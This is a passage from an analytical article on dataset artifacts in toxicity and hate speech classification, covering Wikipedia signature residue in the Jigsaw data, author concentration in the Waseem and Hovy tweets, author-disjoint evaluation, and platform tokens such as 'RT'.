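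The best classifier, with an AUC of 0.966, was a small neural network that used sequences of up to five characters instead of whole words, which helps with misspelled insults. Such a model can also learn from leftover signature text, since "(UTC)" is five characters long and fits in a single sequence.

### The competition data

In December 2017 Jigsaw published a similar collection for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

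The training file has 159,571 comments, of which 15,294 (9.6%) are toxic. The test file has 153,164, but Jigsaw used only 63,978 of them for scoring. The copy in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, leaves out the unscored comments.

More than 4,500 teams took part in the competition, according to *Kaggle* (2018), a competitor's account. Jigsaw later reused the data in a multilingual competition. The company Unitary has published models trained on data from all three of Jigsaw's toxic comment competitions, and these models appear on GitHub's *toxic comments* page. Software that people still use could therefore have learned any cue in the 2017 file.

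### What the cleaning left behind

Wulczyn and colleagues removed HTML and wikitext from the comments before showing them to the crowd workers, but they do not describe any step for handling signatures, which include a time and date in plain text.

Six of the first 20 comments in the Kaggle training file contain such residue. Two end in a bare IP address. One ends in "(talk) 21:51, January 11, 2016 (UTC)", and three others contain "talk" or "contribs", the visible text of signature links. The username that normally comes before these links is missing, so the cleaning program apparently deleted some links together with their text. Five of the six comments have no toxic label, as do 12 of the other 14, so this small sample doesn't show whether the residue is more common in comments with or without that label.

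Ready-made text also remained. One of the 20 comments consists of two standard notices about image copyright, similar to the copied templates that Ruster tried to remove.

Usernames also appear within the sentences of the comments. In the master's dissertation *Detecting toxicity in online discussion*, Graham (2018) used a closely related release of 159,686 comments and noted that nobody had redacted the usernames mentioned in them. These names often belong to someone other than the writer. *Kaggle Toxic Classification EDA*, a Korean-language exploration of the competition data, includes a toxic comment that repeats the same insult about two named editors dozens of times. A classifier that learned those names would treat any mention of the victims as a sign of toxicity.

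An IP address doesn't reliably identify an author either, because people can share an address or use more than one. Someone who has an account may also appear under an IP address. The first comment in the training file ends in one, but its writer complains about the treatment of edits made under "my username" and had presumably forgotten to log in.

### How a signature could predict a reader's judgement

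In Ruster's data, a signature could predict the label directly, because all of an editor's posts from the day before a block counted as disruptive. The Jigsaw labels came from crowd workers, who judged the words of each comment and were asked only about attacks. The cleaned text they read may have included an IP address, which could have swayed a few borderline decisions. For a signature to predict their answers, the people who leave that kind of signature must attack others more or less often than everyone else.

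Human labels also cover attacks that never lead to a block. Wulczyn and colleagues estimated that administrators blocked the attacker within a week in only about 11% of cases.

To find out who attacks whom, the researchers ran their classifier on all the comments from 2015. The attack rates differed considerably between people with and without an account:

| Writer | Accounts or IP addresses | Comments | Share that are attacks |
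|---|---|---|---|
| Not registered | 97,742 | 191,460 | 3.1% |
| Registered | 129,394 | 2,023,559 | 0.5% |

Unregistered writers still accounted for less than half of all attacks because they wrote far fewer comments. Graham found the same pattern in the crowd workers' own labels, where a larger share of toxic comments than of harmless ones came from people who were not logged in.

An IP address is therefore evidence of an attack, but only weak evidence, since about 97% of unregistered writers' comments are harmless. It matters most in borderline cases. If a comment's wording suggested a 30% chance of an attack, and the writer's status were independent of the wording, learning that the writer is unregistered would raise the chance to more than 60%. If two people wrote the same sentence, the classifier might flag only the comment from the one who had not logged in.

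Signatures with a date could have the opposite effect. People who wrote more than 100 comments in 2015 produced over 60% of all comments but only about 30% of the attacks. They are also likely to know that Wikipedia expects them to sign, whereas someone who comes only to insult another editor may not bother. "(UTC)" might therefore be a sign of a harmless comment. This is a guess, because the corpus paper does not report how many attacks were signed.

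The names of a few prolific attackers could also help a classifier predict attacks. In 2015, 34 users wrote almost 9% of the attacks, more than 40 each on average. But almost 80% of the attacks came from over 9,000 users who wrote fewer than five each, so recognising the most prolific attackers would help only a little.

The sampling limits this further. The random sample contains about one in 1,700 comments, so it probably includes none of the attacks by someone who wrote 40. The other sample takes five comments per block, so only people blocked many times can contribute many comments.

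Recognising an author could still help a little. Wulczyn and colleagues split the comments at random, with 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. If all five comments around a block are in the corpus and one of them is in the test set, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set (1 − 0.4⁴). The classifier could then use a distinctive signature to recognise someone with a history of blocks, although most of the comments around a block are not attacks.

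An author-disjoint split would remove this advantage, but the Kaggle file contains only an identifier, the text and the six labels for each comment. To make such a split, researchers would first have to find each comment's author in Wikipedia's page history.

### "Leaky" features in the competition

Some competitors noticed the signatures and IP addresses left in the comments. *Kaggle Toxic Classification EDA* lists "leaky" features, meaning data that may reveal the answer without helping a classifier interpret the text. The list includes IP addresses, links and usernames, and the number of each in a comment. Another feature, "article_id", matches a digit, a colon and two more digits at the end of a comment. Clock times also fit this pattern, so the feature may have picked up incomplete signatures.

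The same page reports that the two files share some IP addresses and links, but only one username. A classifier could use the shared strings to recognise a source it had seen in training. The page also reports that six addresses in the training file, and none in the test file, were on a list of those Wikipedia had blocked. Memorising blocked addresses would therefore not have improved a classifier's test score.

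The username count is probably too low, because the search only finds names inside wikitext links. Jigsaw seems to have cleaned the training and test files differently. Three of the first ten test comments still have double equals signs around a heading, while the headings at the start of the training file no longer have them. If the cleaning also removed the brackets from links in the training file, the search would have missed the names in those links.

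If a classifier learns that IP addresses in general go with toxic comments, it would react even to addresses that were not in its training data. A model that works with short character sequences can learn this from combinations of digits and full stops that many addresses share.

None of this evidence shows how much the cues affected the scores. *Kaggle Toxic Classification EDA* uses "all features except leaky ones" in its final model and has no second model that includes the leaky features for comparison. Traces of signatures may still have influenced the final model, because it uses a count of words in capitals, including "(UTC)", made before the text was cleaned.

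Other competitors may have left the addresses in. In the forum thread *Kaggle NLP Competition*, a gold-medal winner lists cleaning steps such as expanding contractions, converting to lowercase and removing special symbols. The list has no step for usernames or IP addresses, but it is brief and may be incomplete.

### What the error analyses can detect

The most detailed published study of mistakes on the Kaggle data does not mention these cues. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of neural network and two linear models, then combined their predictions. The combination had an AUC of 0.983 and a macro F1 of 0.79. For the "toxic" label, it missed 1,794 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1,581 others. The researchers read 200 of each type of error.

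Half of the missed comments contained no common swear or hate words, and 30% contained rare or misspelled words. Among the wrongly flagged comments, 60% contained swear words and 17% quoted or referred to someone else's toxic language. The researchers thought that 53% of the wrongly flagged comments were toxic and had been mislabelled. None of their categories concerns signatures, usernames or IP addresses.

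This suggests that most of the visible errors have more ordinary causes. But a spurious cue that works on the test data produces more correct answers than wrong ones, and the study examined only wrong answers. Someone reading a wrongly flagged comment that contains both a swear word and an IP address would also tend to blame the swear word.

Wulczyn and colleagues compared the share of comments that their classifier labelled as attacks with the share that crowd workers did, separately for logged-in and unregistered writers. Within each group, the two shares were similar, so the higher attack rate among unregistered writers is unlikely to be a classifier error. However, a classifier that raised the score of every comment with an IP address by just the right amount would also pass this test, because the group's total would be correct even if individual writers were treated unfairly.

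The presence of signatures and IP addresses in the Jigsaw data is therefore well documented, but the models' reliance on them is not. Researchers could measure that reliance by deleting these strings, then rescoring the comments or retraining the models.

### From IP addresses to temporary accounts

The English Wikipedia stopped showing the public the IP addresses of new logged-out editors on 4 November 2025, according to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts. *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025) reports that the software now gives these editors a temporary account with a name like "~2025-01234-78". Administrators and some other trusted users can still look up the addresses.

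A classifier trained on the older comments has never seen the names that now replace logged-out editors' IP addresses. If it had learned to treat an IP address as a warning sign, it would probably give a new comment from a logged-out editor a lower score than it would have given the same words before the change. It would then wrongly flag fewer of these editors' harmless comments, but it would also miss some attacks that it would previously have caught only because of the address. If it had ignored addresses, its scores would change little. A shift in scores after November 2025 would not by itself prove that the classifier had relied on addresses, because the people who edit without logging in and the things they write may have changed too.

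Training on newer comments could bring the problem back. The new names all begin with a tilde and a year, so they are easier to recognise than IP addresses, whose first digits vary. The year would also show roughly when the editor wrote the comment.

Replacing each name or address with the same placeholder would hide whose it is, but the classifier could still learn that the placeholder means "not logged in". Deleting the names and addresses would remove that information too, so deletion is better for a classifier meant to classify comments by their language alone.

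## The Waseem and Hovy tweets: two authors behind most of the hateful messages

If a few people wrote most of the disruptive posts, a classifier can recognise them by their favourite words and subjects, even after names and addresses are deleted. Recognising people could help a classifier only a little on the Jigsaw comments, because thousands of users wrote the attacks. But in the Waseem and Hovy tweets, one of the most widely used datasets for training hate speech classifiers, two users wrote about 65% of the hateful messages.

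Waseem and Hovy (2016) published these tweets with their paper *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) tested two leading classifiers on tweets by authors who were not in the training data, and both missed nearly all the hateful ones, as they reported in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*. Although those classifiers are now obsolete, how the data is split still matters.

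### How a few users came to dominate

Waseem and Hovy first looked by hand for common slurs and for topics that attract hateful remarks, and noted a small number of prolific users. They then collected tweets for two months using 17 search terms. One was "MKR", for the Australian cooking show My Kitchen Rules, whose viewers often made sexist remarks about the female contestants. They labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets they retrieved.

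| Label | Tweets | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 3,383 | 613 |
| Racist | 1,972 | 9 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 614 |

Only nine users wrote the almost 2,000 racist tweets, and one of them wrote 1,927 of the 1,942 still online in May 2017, according to *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (Klubička and Fernández, 2018). Two other users wrote 1,320 and 964 of the 3,126 sexist tweets still online. Klubička and Fernández concluded that the racist tweets represented only what those few users wrote, not racism in general. Arango and colleagues later added new measurements of how this concentration of authors affects classifiers, but they were wrong to call the problem itself "previously unknown".

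An author's screen name may have influenced the labels. Under the last of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria for offensive tweets, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic counts as offensive if it contains an offensive screen name. Klubička and Fernández connect this criterion with the main author of the racist tweets, who had an anti-Islam screen name. If the labellers did apply it to authors' own screen names, a classifier that recognised this author would reproduce the labels even where the wording was mild.

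The input to the first classifier for these tweets also included a direct clue to the author, the user's profile description. Waseem and Hovy gave the classifier sequences of up to four characters from each tweet and description, and it reached an F1 of 73.9%. A profile description seldom changes, so it can identify an author much as signatures do in Wikipedia's deletion discussions.

### What recognising two users would achieve

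Arango and colleagues used a thought experiment to show how much a classifier could gain from identifying authors. In their copy of the data, 20% of the tweets were sexist and 12% were racist. One user had written 44% of the sexist tweets, and another had written 96% of the racist ones. Suppose a program can identify only these two users, and labels every tweet by the first "sexist", every tweet by the second "racist" and all other tweets "neither".

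If all of each user's tweets belonged to the class in question, a set of 2,500 tweets with these proportions would give the following results.

| Class | Tweets | Correctly labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 500 | 220 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Racist | 300 | 288 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 1,700 | 1,700 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The precision for "neither" is 1,700/1,992, because the program also gives this label to the 292 hateful tweets by other people. It labels 2,208 tweets correctly, an accuracy of 88%. Its macro F1 is 84%, and its F1 weighted by class size is 87%. Arango and colleagues report 87% for both averages, but only the weighted one matches the shares they give. Rounding is too small to explain the difference.

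The program identifies two users rather than hate speech, so it would be useless on tweets by anyone else. The thought experiment also assumes that it recognises them without error. A real classifier without access to usernames would have to recognise them from the text, which is easier than one might expect. Meisenbacher and colleagues achieved 88% accuracy in author recognition on a ten-author subset of this dataset.

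### Two errors unrelated to authors

Arango and colleagues examined two classifiers, one from Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) and one from Agrawal and Awekar (2018), with reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. They reproduced these scores almost exactly, then found an error in each team's procedure that would have inflated the score even if every tweet had come from a different author.

Badjatiya's classifier had two stages. A neural network first learned from the labels to represent each word as a list of numbers, and decision trees then classified each tweet by the average of its words' lists. The team kept test tweets away from the decision trees but trained the neural network on the whole dataset, so the lists contained information about the test tweets' labels. When Arango and colleagues trained both stages on the training tweets alone, macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%.

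To compensate for the shortage of hateful tweets, Agrawal and Awekar included each one three times. Oversampling like this is legitimate for training data, but they made the copies before splitting off the test set. If the test set is 15% of the data, the chance that both other copies of a hateful test tweet are also in the test set is only 0.15², or about 2%. The other 98% of hateful test tweets have a copy in the training set, where a classifier can memorise them. Arango and colleagues illustrate the problem with a figure of 38%, which understates it because it is the share of all original hateful tweets with copies in both sets, and many of those tweets had all their copies in the training set. When only the training set contained copies, macro F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

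These corrected scores still come from random splits, so the same people wrote the training and test tweets. Both scores are lower than the 84% that the imaginary two-user program would achieve.

### Testing on unseen authors

Arango and colleagues next made three author-disjoint splits and merged "sexist" and "racist" into a single hateful class. The table shows averages over the three splits.

| Classifier | Precision, hateful | Recall, hateful | F1, hateful | Macro F1 |
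|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues | 68.8% | 15.4% | 23.5% | 43.9% |
| Agrawal and Awekar | 75.3% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 34.9% |

A program that never flagged anything would average a macro F1 of about 32% on these test sets, so the second classifier had learned almost nothing that worked on new authors.

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review of the field, cites this experiment as proof that both models had overfitted to authors by learning the habits of particular people. Arango and colleagues interpret their results the same way. But separating the users also changed the class balance and the topics, and either change could have lowered the scores.

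Class balance differed between the datasets. About 32% of the tweets in the full dataset were hateful, compared with 33%, 59% and 66% in the three author-disjoint test sets, according to the paper's appendix. Macro F1 depends on these shares, so 79.6% and 34.9% are not quite comparable. Recall for the hateful class is a better measure because it considers only hateful tweets. On random splits, the corrected version of Agrawal and Awekar's classifier found 77% of the sexist tweets and 81% of the racist ones. On unseen authors, it found 3.5% of all hateful tweets. The author-disjoint training sets contained somewhat fewer hateful tweets than the random ones, which may have made the classifier flag fewer tweets, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

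The main author of the racist tweets was always in the training set, so at most about 4% of the racist tweets could appear in a test set. In the third split, the only sexist tweets in the test set came from the most prolific sexist user. Going by the shares the paper reports, that user wrote about 1,300 of the 1,335 hateful test tweets. The second split's test set included the second most prolific sexist user, who probably wrote about two thirds of its hateful tweets. The averages therefore depend heavily on how well the classifiers handled these two users' tweets. The first split is the most informative, because its hateful test tweets came from hundreds of less prolific users and its class balance was close to normal, but the paper gives no separate scores for it.

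### Football commentators and other topics

Different people write about different things, so a classifier that has learned topics will also do badly when the test authors are new. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) found clear evidence of such learning in *Detection of Abusive Language*, published a month before the paper by Arango and colleagues. They ranked the words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

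PMI(word, abusive) = log [P(word, abusive) / (P(word) × P(abusive))]

A word's PMI is zero if the word is as common in abusive tweets as in the whole dataset, and it rises as the word becomes more concentrated in abusive tweets. In another dataset, whose creators sampled tweets almost at random, the ten highest-ranked words were all insults, slurs or obscenities. In Waseem and Hovy's data, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". The dataset contains many remarks about whether women should comment on football, and very few ordinary tweets about sport to balance them.

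To test whether a classifier would rely on these words, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the dataset and applied it to 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of the tweets as abusive, but by a manual check at most 5% of the 500 were, so its false positive rate was at least 68%. Because the new tweets were a random sample from Twitter, this result does not depend on recognising an author's style.

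In another experiment, Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the dataset before training and testing, and macro F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%. These drops are minimum estimates of the effect, because the 25 words were only 0.2% of the vocabulary and the researchers expected that many other biased words remained.

They also trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. After training on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, its macro F1 on five other datasets was between 53.0% and 61.7%. It did much better after training on the Jigsaw comments, scoring 85.8% on the nearly random set of tweets, compared with 87.3% when trained on those tweets. Tweets contain no Wikipedia signatures, so leftover signatures cannot have been essential to the classifier trained on Jigsaw.

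The football words may have entered the data through one prolific user. Wiegand and colleagues attribute them to the way Waseem and Hovy collected the tweets, but none of the 17 search terms concerns sport. Wiegand and colleagues list this user, who posted the 1,320 sexist tweets, under the display name "Yes You're Sexist", which suggests that the account quoted sexist remarks to criticise them. Two other findings fit this guess. "Not", "sexist" and "#notsexist" are among the ten most frequent terms in the sexist tweets, as they would be if the account collected remarks by people who denied being sexist. Klubička and Fernández found that about 30% of the hateful tweets contain "RT", the marker for a retweet or quotation, and that the labels did not distinguish repeating a hateful remark from objecting to it.

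If the guess is right, the word "football" indicated the author as well as the topic, and one of the two users who wrote most of the "hateful" tweets opposed sexism. Anyone with the original data could check by counting how many people wrote the tweets about football, which neither paper reports.

Meisenbacher and colleagues looked for the author effect more directly. In their BERT classifier for tweets by ten of these users, the author accounted for 61% of the variance in the hate speech score. Some of these users wrote mostly hateful tweets and others hardly any, so even a perfect classifier would show a strong association. The false positive rates are better evidence because they concern only harmless tweets. They averaged 16% across the users, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the classifier wrongly flagged some users' tweets much more often than others'. These rates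 are uncertain, though, since the least active of the ten users had only about five tweets in the test set.

The author-disjoint scores therefore show that the classifiers had learned something that did not carry over to new people, but not how much of it was personal style and how much was topic. To separate the two, researchers could keep the test tweets fixed and train the classifier twice, once with other tweets by the same authors and once with tweets by different people on the same topics. That comparison is impossible for the racist tweets in this dataset, because almost all of them came from one person.

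### A cap on tweets per user

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class. This left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. To replace some of the lost examples, they added 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson and colleagues (2017), with the same cap. When no author appeared in both the training and test data, macro F1 on the new set was 78.4% for Badjatiya's classifier and 75.8% for Agrawal and Awekar's.

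A classifier could have reached part of these scores by learning a new spurious cue, the collection a tweet came from. About half of the hateful tweets now came from Davidson's collection, and none of the harmless ones did. Any difference between the two collections, such as slang or typical subjects, would have helped to predict the label, even for unseen authors.

The more demanding test used HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants that Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019) describe in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*. Arango and colleagues trained each classifier once on the original data and once on the repaired data, then tested both versions on 9,000 HatEval tweets.

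| Classifier and training data | F1, hateful | Macro F1 | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya, original | 21.1% | 47.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| Badjatiya, repaired | 52.8% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Agrawal and Awekar, original | 21.6% | 47.2% | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Agrawal and Awekar, repaired | 62.3% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 67.5% |

After retraining, F1 for hateful tweets more than doubled for both classifiers, a rise that Arango and colleagues emphasise, but accuracy fell. The classifiers found many more hateful tweets mainly because they flagged many more tweets of every kind, including more than half of the harmless ones. Because 42% of the HatEval tweets are hateful, a program that flagged every tweet would reach an F1 of 59%. Badjatiya's retrained classifier still scored below that, and the other scored only three points above it.

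One reason may be that the share of hateful tweets in the training data had risen from 32% to 42%. Averaging the recall of the two classes is a simple way to allow for this, since a program that guesses at random scores 50% however often it flags a tweet. By this measure, Badjatiya's classifier went from 54.2% to 53.4% and Agrawal and Awekar's from 53.3% to 59.9%. The changes seem to have helped the second classifier somewhat and the first not at all. Arango and colleagues introduced the cap and the extra tweets together, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

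Wiegand and colleagues also recommend limiting the number of posts per author. For topic words, they suggest adding random tweets that contain words like "football", most of which will be harmless. Dixon and colleagues used a similar remedy for group terms. Limiting posts per author could reduce both problems if the football tweets did come mainly from one account.

### The dispute over user identifiers

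Both a cap and an author-disjoint split require knowing which posts have the same author. Waseem and Hovy had released tweet identifiers, which other researchers could use to download the tweets and their authors' account details. Davidson's public dataset contains only text and labels, but the team privately gave Arango and colleagues the information needed to group the tweets by user.

The HatEval organisers refused a similar request. They cited the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and argued that hate speech detection should concern language and not users. In the published data, they had replaced Twitter's identifiers with new tweet numbers. Basile and colleagues say that some of the tweets came from the posting histories of "identified haters". This method can easily produce many tweets by the same person, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

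Grouping a dataset's posts by author raises a serious privacy concern, because someone who recognises one post can link its author to all the others, even if the usernames are gone. Some of those posts are labelled "hateful", perhaps wrongly. Publishing the text also makes it harder for people to withdraw what they wrote. When researchers share only tweet identifiers, a deleted tweet disappears from later copies of the dataset.

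Wanting a classifier to judge only language is a weak reason to ignore who wrote the posts, because testing whether it does so requires that information. Arango and colleagues went too far when they concluded that hate speech detection is also about users. Their experiments support using author information to design a fair test, which does not require giving that information to the classifier.

They asked dataset creators to at least disclose whether a large share of the messages came from the same users. Creators could also split the data themselves so that no user appears in both the training and test sets, and publish only those two sets. Neither option requires releasing user identifiers.

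Leaving out identifiers protects authors only partly, because their style remains in the text. When Meisenbacher and colleagues replaced names and other personal details in the tweets with placeholders, a simple classifier still identified the right author 83.5% of the time, down from 88.2%. The replacement also lowered the F1 score for hate speech from 91.0% to 87.6%.

Relying on tweet identifiers also means that the dataset shrinks whenever someone deletes a tweet or an account disappears. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports that only about 10,000 of Waseem and Hovy's tweets could still be found, and that just six of them were racist. The main author's account had probably disappeared. Anyone who downloads the tweets today will therefore get a very different dataset from the one Arango and colleagues studied.

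### Author-disjoint tests in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies of online posts separate authors between training and test data. *FISSION* (2026), a study of how to detect automated accounts on Twitter and Wikipedia, is especially strict. It requires that no data from a test account influence any part of the system that scores that account, including the features, the classifier and the threshold for flagging. This rule would also have prevented the error made by Badjatiya's team, which computed its features from the test tweets.

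Other studies address the side effects that complicated the results of Arango and colleagues. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) predicts whether posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange are helpful. It puts each user in only one part of the data and gives each part equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful posts, so a drop in the score cannot come from a change in class balance. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) keeps each user in a single fold during cross-validation and adds a second test, in which the model trains on people who first appeared before 2022 and is tested on those who appeared later. The second test shows whether a model depends on the period as well as on the people, a question left unresolved for Ruster's oldest deletion discussions.

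Hate speech research has been slower to change. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) uses Davidson's tweets and describes a test set with the same mix of classes as the full dataset. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does the same with about 530,000 tweets from two merged collections. It also removes duplicates and mentions of other users, which prevents some leakage, but an author's tweets can still end up in both the training and test sets. Researchers cannot separate the tweets by author in the public version of Davidson's dataset.

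How much this matters depends on how many posts each person wrote. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) split 286,994 Reddit posts by author and obtained an F1 of 89.3%. The 143,497 anxiety posts came from 86,880 people, fewer than two posts each on average, so even a random split would have given a classifier little chance to learn individual habits. The other half, ordinary posts used for comparison, lacked consistent user identifiers. Utsa reports checking that no author appeared in more than one part of the split, but it is hard to see how that check could have covered the comparison posts.

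## Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront: tokens that belong to the platform

A dataset can contain misleading tokens even without prolific authors and one-sided topics, because each website's conventions show up in its text. On Twitter, for example, people traditionally began a retweet with "RT" and the original author's username. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) ranked the tokens most strongly associated with hate speech on four platforms. On Twitter, "RT" came third and "[user]", their placeholder for usernames, came fifth.

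They then trained classifiers on posts with misleading tokens removed or masked. The results are informative about group terms such as "muslim" but much less so about formatting, because they did not remove or mask "RT" or "[user]".

### The four datasets

Ramponi and Tonelli chose datasets whose creators had not searched for keywords or particular users, since such searches can fill a dataset with posts on a few topics or by a few authors. Gab is a social network known for light moderation, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

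| Platform | Posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 21,576 | 1,688 (7.8%) |
| Twitter | 74,491 | 3,937 (5.3%) |
| Gab | 26,614 | 1,785 (6.7%) |
| Stormfront | 10,448 | 1,192 (11.4%) |

(The Gab total is the sum of the two classes. The paper also gives a total of 27,014, which doesn't match them.)

The team cleaned all four datasets the same way. They replaced usernames, web addresses and email addresses with placeholders, split hashtags into words and lowercased everything, which turned "RT" into "rt". They also deleted duplicates, including 10,911 from the Twitter data, where some tweets had more than 100 copies. Many copies differed only in their links, so the team looked for duplicates after inserting the placeholders. Otherwise, copies of a tweet could have been in both the training and test sets, and a much-copied tweet would have inflated the score of every word in it.

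### Scoring tokens with pointwise mutual information

To rank the tokens, Ramponi and Tonelli used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure with which Wiegand and colleagues found the football words in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. An equivalent form of its formula is:

PMI(t, hateful) = log₂ [P(t | hateful) / P(t)]

P(t | hateful) is the share of hateful posts that contain the token t, and P(t) is the share of all posts that contain it. With a base-2 logarithm, a value of 1 means the token is twice as common in hateful posts as in the whole dataset.

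Plain PMI favours rare tokens, because a token that occurs in one hateful post and nowhere else gets the highest possible value. The team's code, now part of the text-analysis tool Variationist, corrects for this by multiplying the PMI by the number of hateful posts that contain the token. It counts each token at most once per post.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tweets, 100 are hateful. The token "rt" occurs in 300 tweets, 60 of them hateful, and a rare slur occurs in eight, all hateful.

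| Token | P(t \| hateful) | P(t) | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rt" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 60.0 |
| Rare slur | 0.08 | 0.008 | 3.32 | 26.6 |

The slur has the higher PMI, but the weighting ranks "rt" first. That ranking makes sense for finding tokens that could affect many classifications, although 240 of the 300 tweets containing "rt" are harmless.

In the real data, the top ten tokens differed by platform. On Gab they included "jews", "islam" and "muslim", and on Stormfront "white", "black" and "race". The top two on Reddit were fragments of a slur against disabled people, because BERT's tokeniser splits rare words. Twitter's top ten included "hate", "idiot", "trump" and "people", along with "rt" and "[user]".

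Ramponi and Tonelli don't explain how "rt" and "[user]" became associated with hateful tweets. Both may partly reflect retweeting, because a traditional retweet contains both tokens. People also often mention the person they are attacking, so "[user]" may reflect a real feature of hostile tweets, although it is just as likely to fit a friendly reply.

### Averaging across platforms

Ramponi and Tonelli wanted to find tokens that indicate hate speech on many sites, so they combined the four rankings. Their code takes the logarithm of each weighted PMI, sets negative results to zero and rescales the values so that the highest token on each platform gets 1. A token's final score is the average of its four platform scores. (The formula in the paper takes the logarithm after rescaling, which would make the scores zero or negative. The published scores fit the order in the code.)

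In the invented example, the logarithms are 5.9 for "rt" and 4.7 for the slur. If the highest logarithm for any token on the platform is 7, the rescaled scores are 0.84 and 0.68. If "rt" scores zero on the other three platforms and the slur scores 0.68 on all four, their averages are 0.21 and 0.68.

In the real ranking, "rt" and "[user]" dropped out of the top ten, which now included "white", "black", "jews", "hate", "women" and "people". The averaging works well for finding widely shared cues, but it also hides tokens that are specific to a single platform.

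### Four kinds of token

Two annotators with a background in linguistics and experience working against hate speech labelled the 200 highest-ranked tokens. For each token, they read five randomly chosen posts that contained it, then decided whether it was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority. These two decisions sorted the tokens into four categories.

| | Refers to a minority | Does not refer to a minority |
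|---|---|---|
| Authentic: may help to detect hate speech | Slurs and stereotyping terms | Swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| Spurious: should not indicate hate speech | Group terms such as "muslim" and "women" | "people", "streets", "yeah", "RT" |

Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69 before the annotators discussed their disagreements and 0.83 afterwards. Fragments were especially difficult, because the same few letters can appear in both a slur and an ordinary word. The published lists of spurious tokens contain 40 group terms and 82 other tokens.

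The categories depend on judgement as well as statistics. "Illegal", "genocide", "burn" and "murdered" are among the 82 other spurious tokens, although any of them could be part of a threat or an attack, while "kill" counts as authentic. A classifier that gives some weight to "burn" is not necessarily making the same kind of mistake as one that gives weight to "rt".

### Removal and masking

The team trained BERT on each platform's posts and tested it on all four. In some versions they removed spurious tokens from the training posts, and in others they replaced each one with the same reserved placeholder. They left the test posts unchanged. Each result is an average of three training runs.

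In these experiments, the classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless posts containing a group term that were flagged. The table gives results for the classifier trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, then averages over all 12 tests in which the training and test platforms differed.

| Treatment of training posts | Macro F1, Twitter to Stormfront | False positive rate, Twitter to Stormfront | Macro F1, average | False positive rate, average |
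|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.68% | 40.17% | 63.98% | 23.62% |
| Other spurious tokens removed | 65.83% | 54.24% | 63.90% | 25.63% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 67.11% | 36.85% | 63.90% | 23.16% |
| Group terms removed | 66.95% | 21.74% | 62.61% | 17.20% |
| Group terms masked | 63.13% | 11.59% | 62.03% | 11.80% |

Masking group terms reduced false positives more than removing them did in all 12 tests. On average, masking halved the false positive rate compared with no treatment, but it also lowered macro F1 by about two points.

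For the other spurious tokens, masking looked much better on Stormfront than elsewhere. It had a lower false positive rate than removal in six of the 12 tests, a higher rate in four and the same rate in two. Even on Stormfront, masking improved on the untreated classifier by only 3.3 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (5.3 points untreated and 7.4 masked). The average improvement from masking was half a point. Removal did noticeable harm, but mainly to the classifier trained on Twitter.

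Ramponi and Tonelli also tried training only on the third of the posts whose predicted class fluctuated most during an earlier training run, a method that needs no list of words. The method had helped with other language tasks, but here the average false positive rate rose to 25.96% and macro F1 fell to 62.85%.

### Why masking may work better

The untreated BERT flagged harmless posts such as "what have jews done to you?" If this were a training post, removing "jews" would leave "what have done to you?", while masking it would leave "what have X done to you?", where X is the placeholder.

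Group terms are common in hateful posts, so a classifier trained on posts where X replaces these terms can learn that X is a sign of hate. This association has no effect on the test posts, because X never occurs in them. If the terms are removed instead, the classifier cannot learn this association and may rely more on the neighbouring words, which do occur in new posts. Ramponi and Tonelli offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure which words gained influence.

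The explanation would also account for why removal harmed the classifier trained on Twitter. Without "people", "country" and "illegal", the classifier has to rely more on the remaining words in a hateful tweet, which often include group terms. That shift would raise a false positive rate measured only on posts with group terms. However, this rate mostly did not increase for the classifiers trained on Reddit and Stormfront, so the effect is not general.

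A simpler possible explanation is that masking preserves sentence structure. Removal leaves ungrammatical training posts that resemble real posts less. The experiments can't separate this explanation from the redistribution of evidence.

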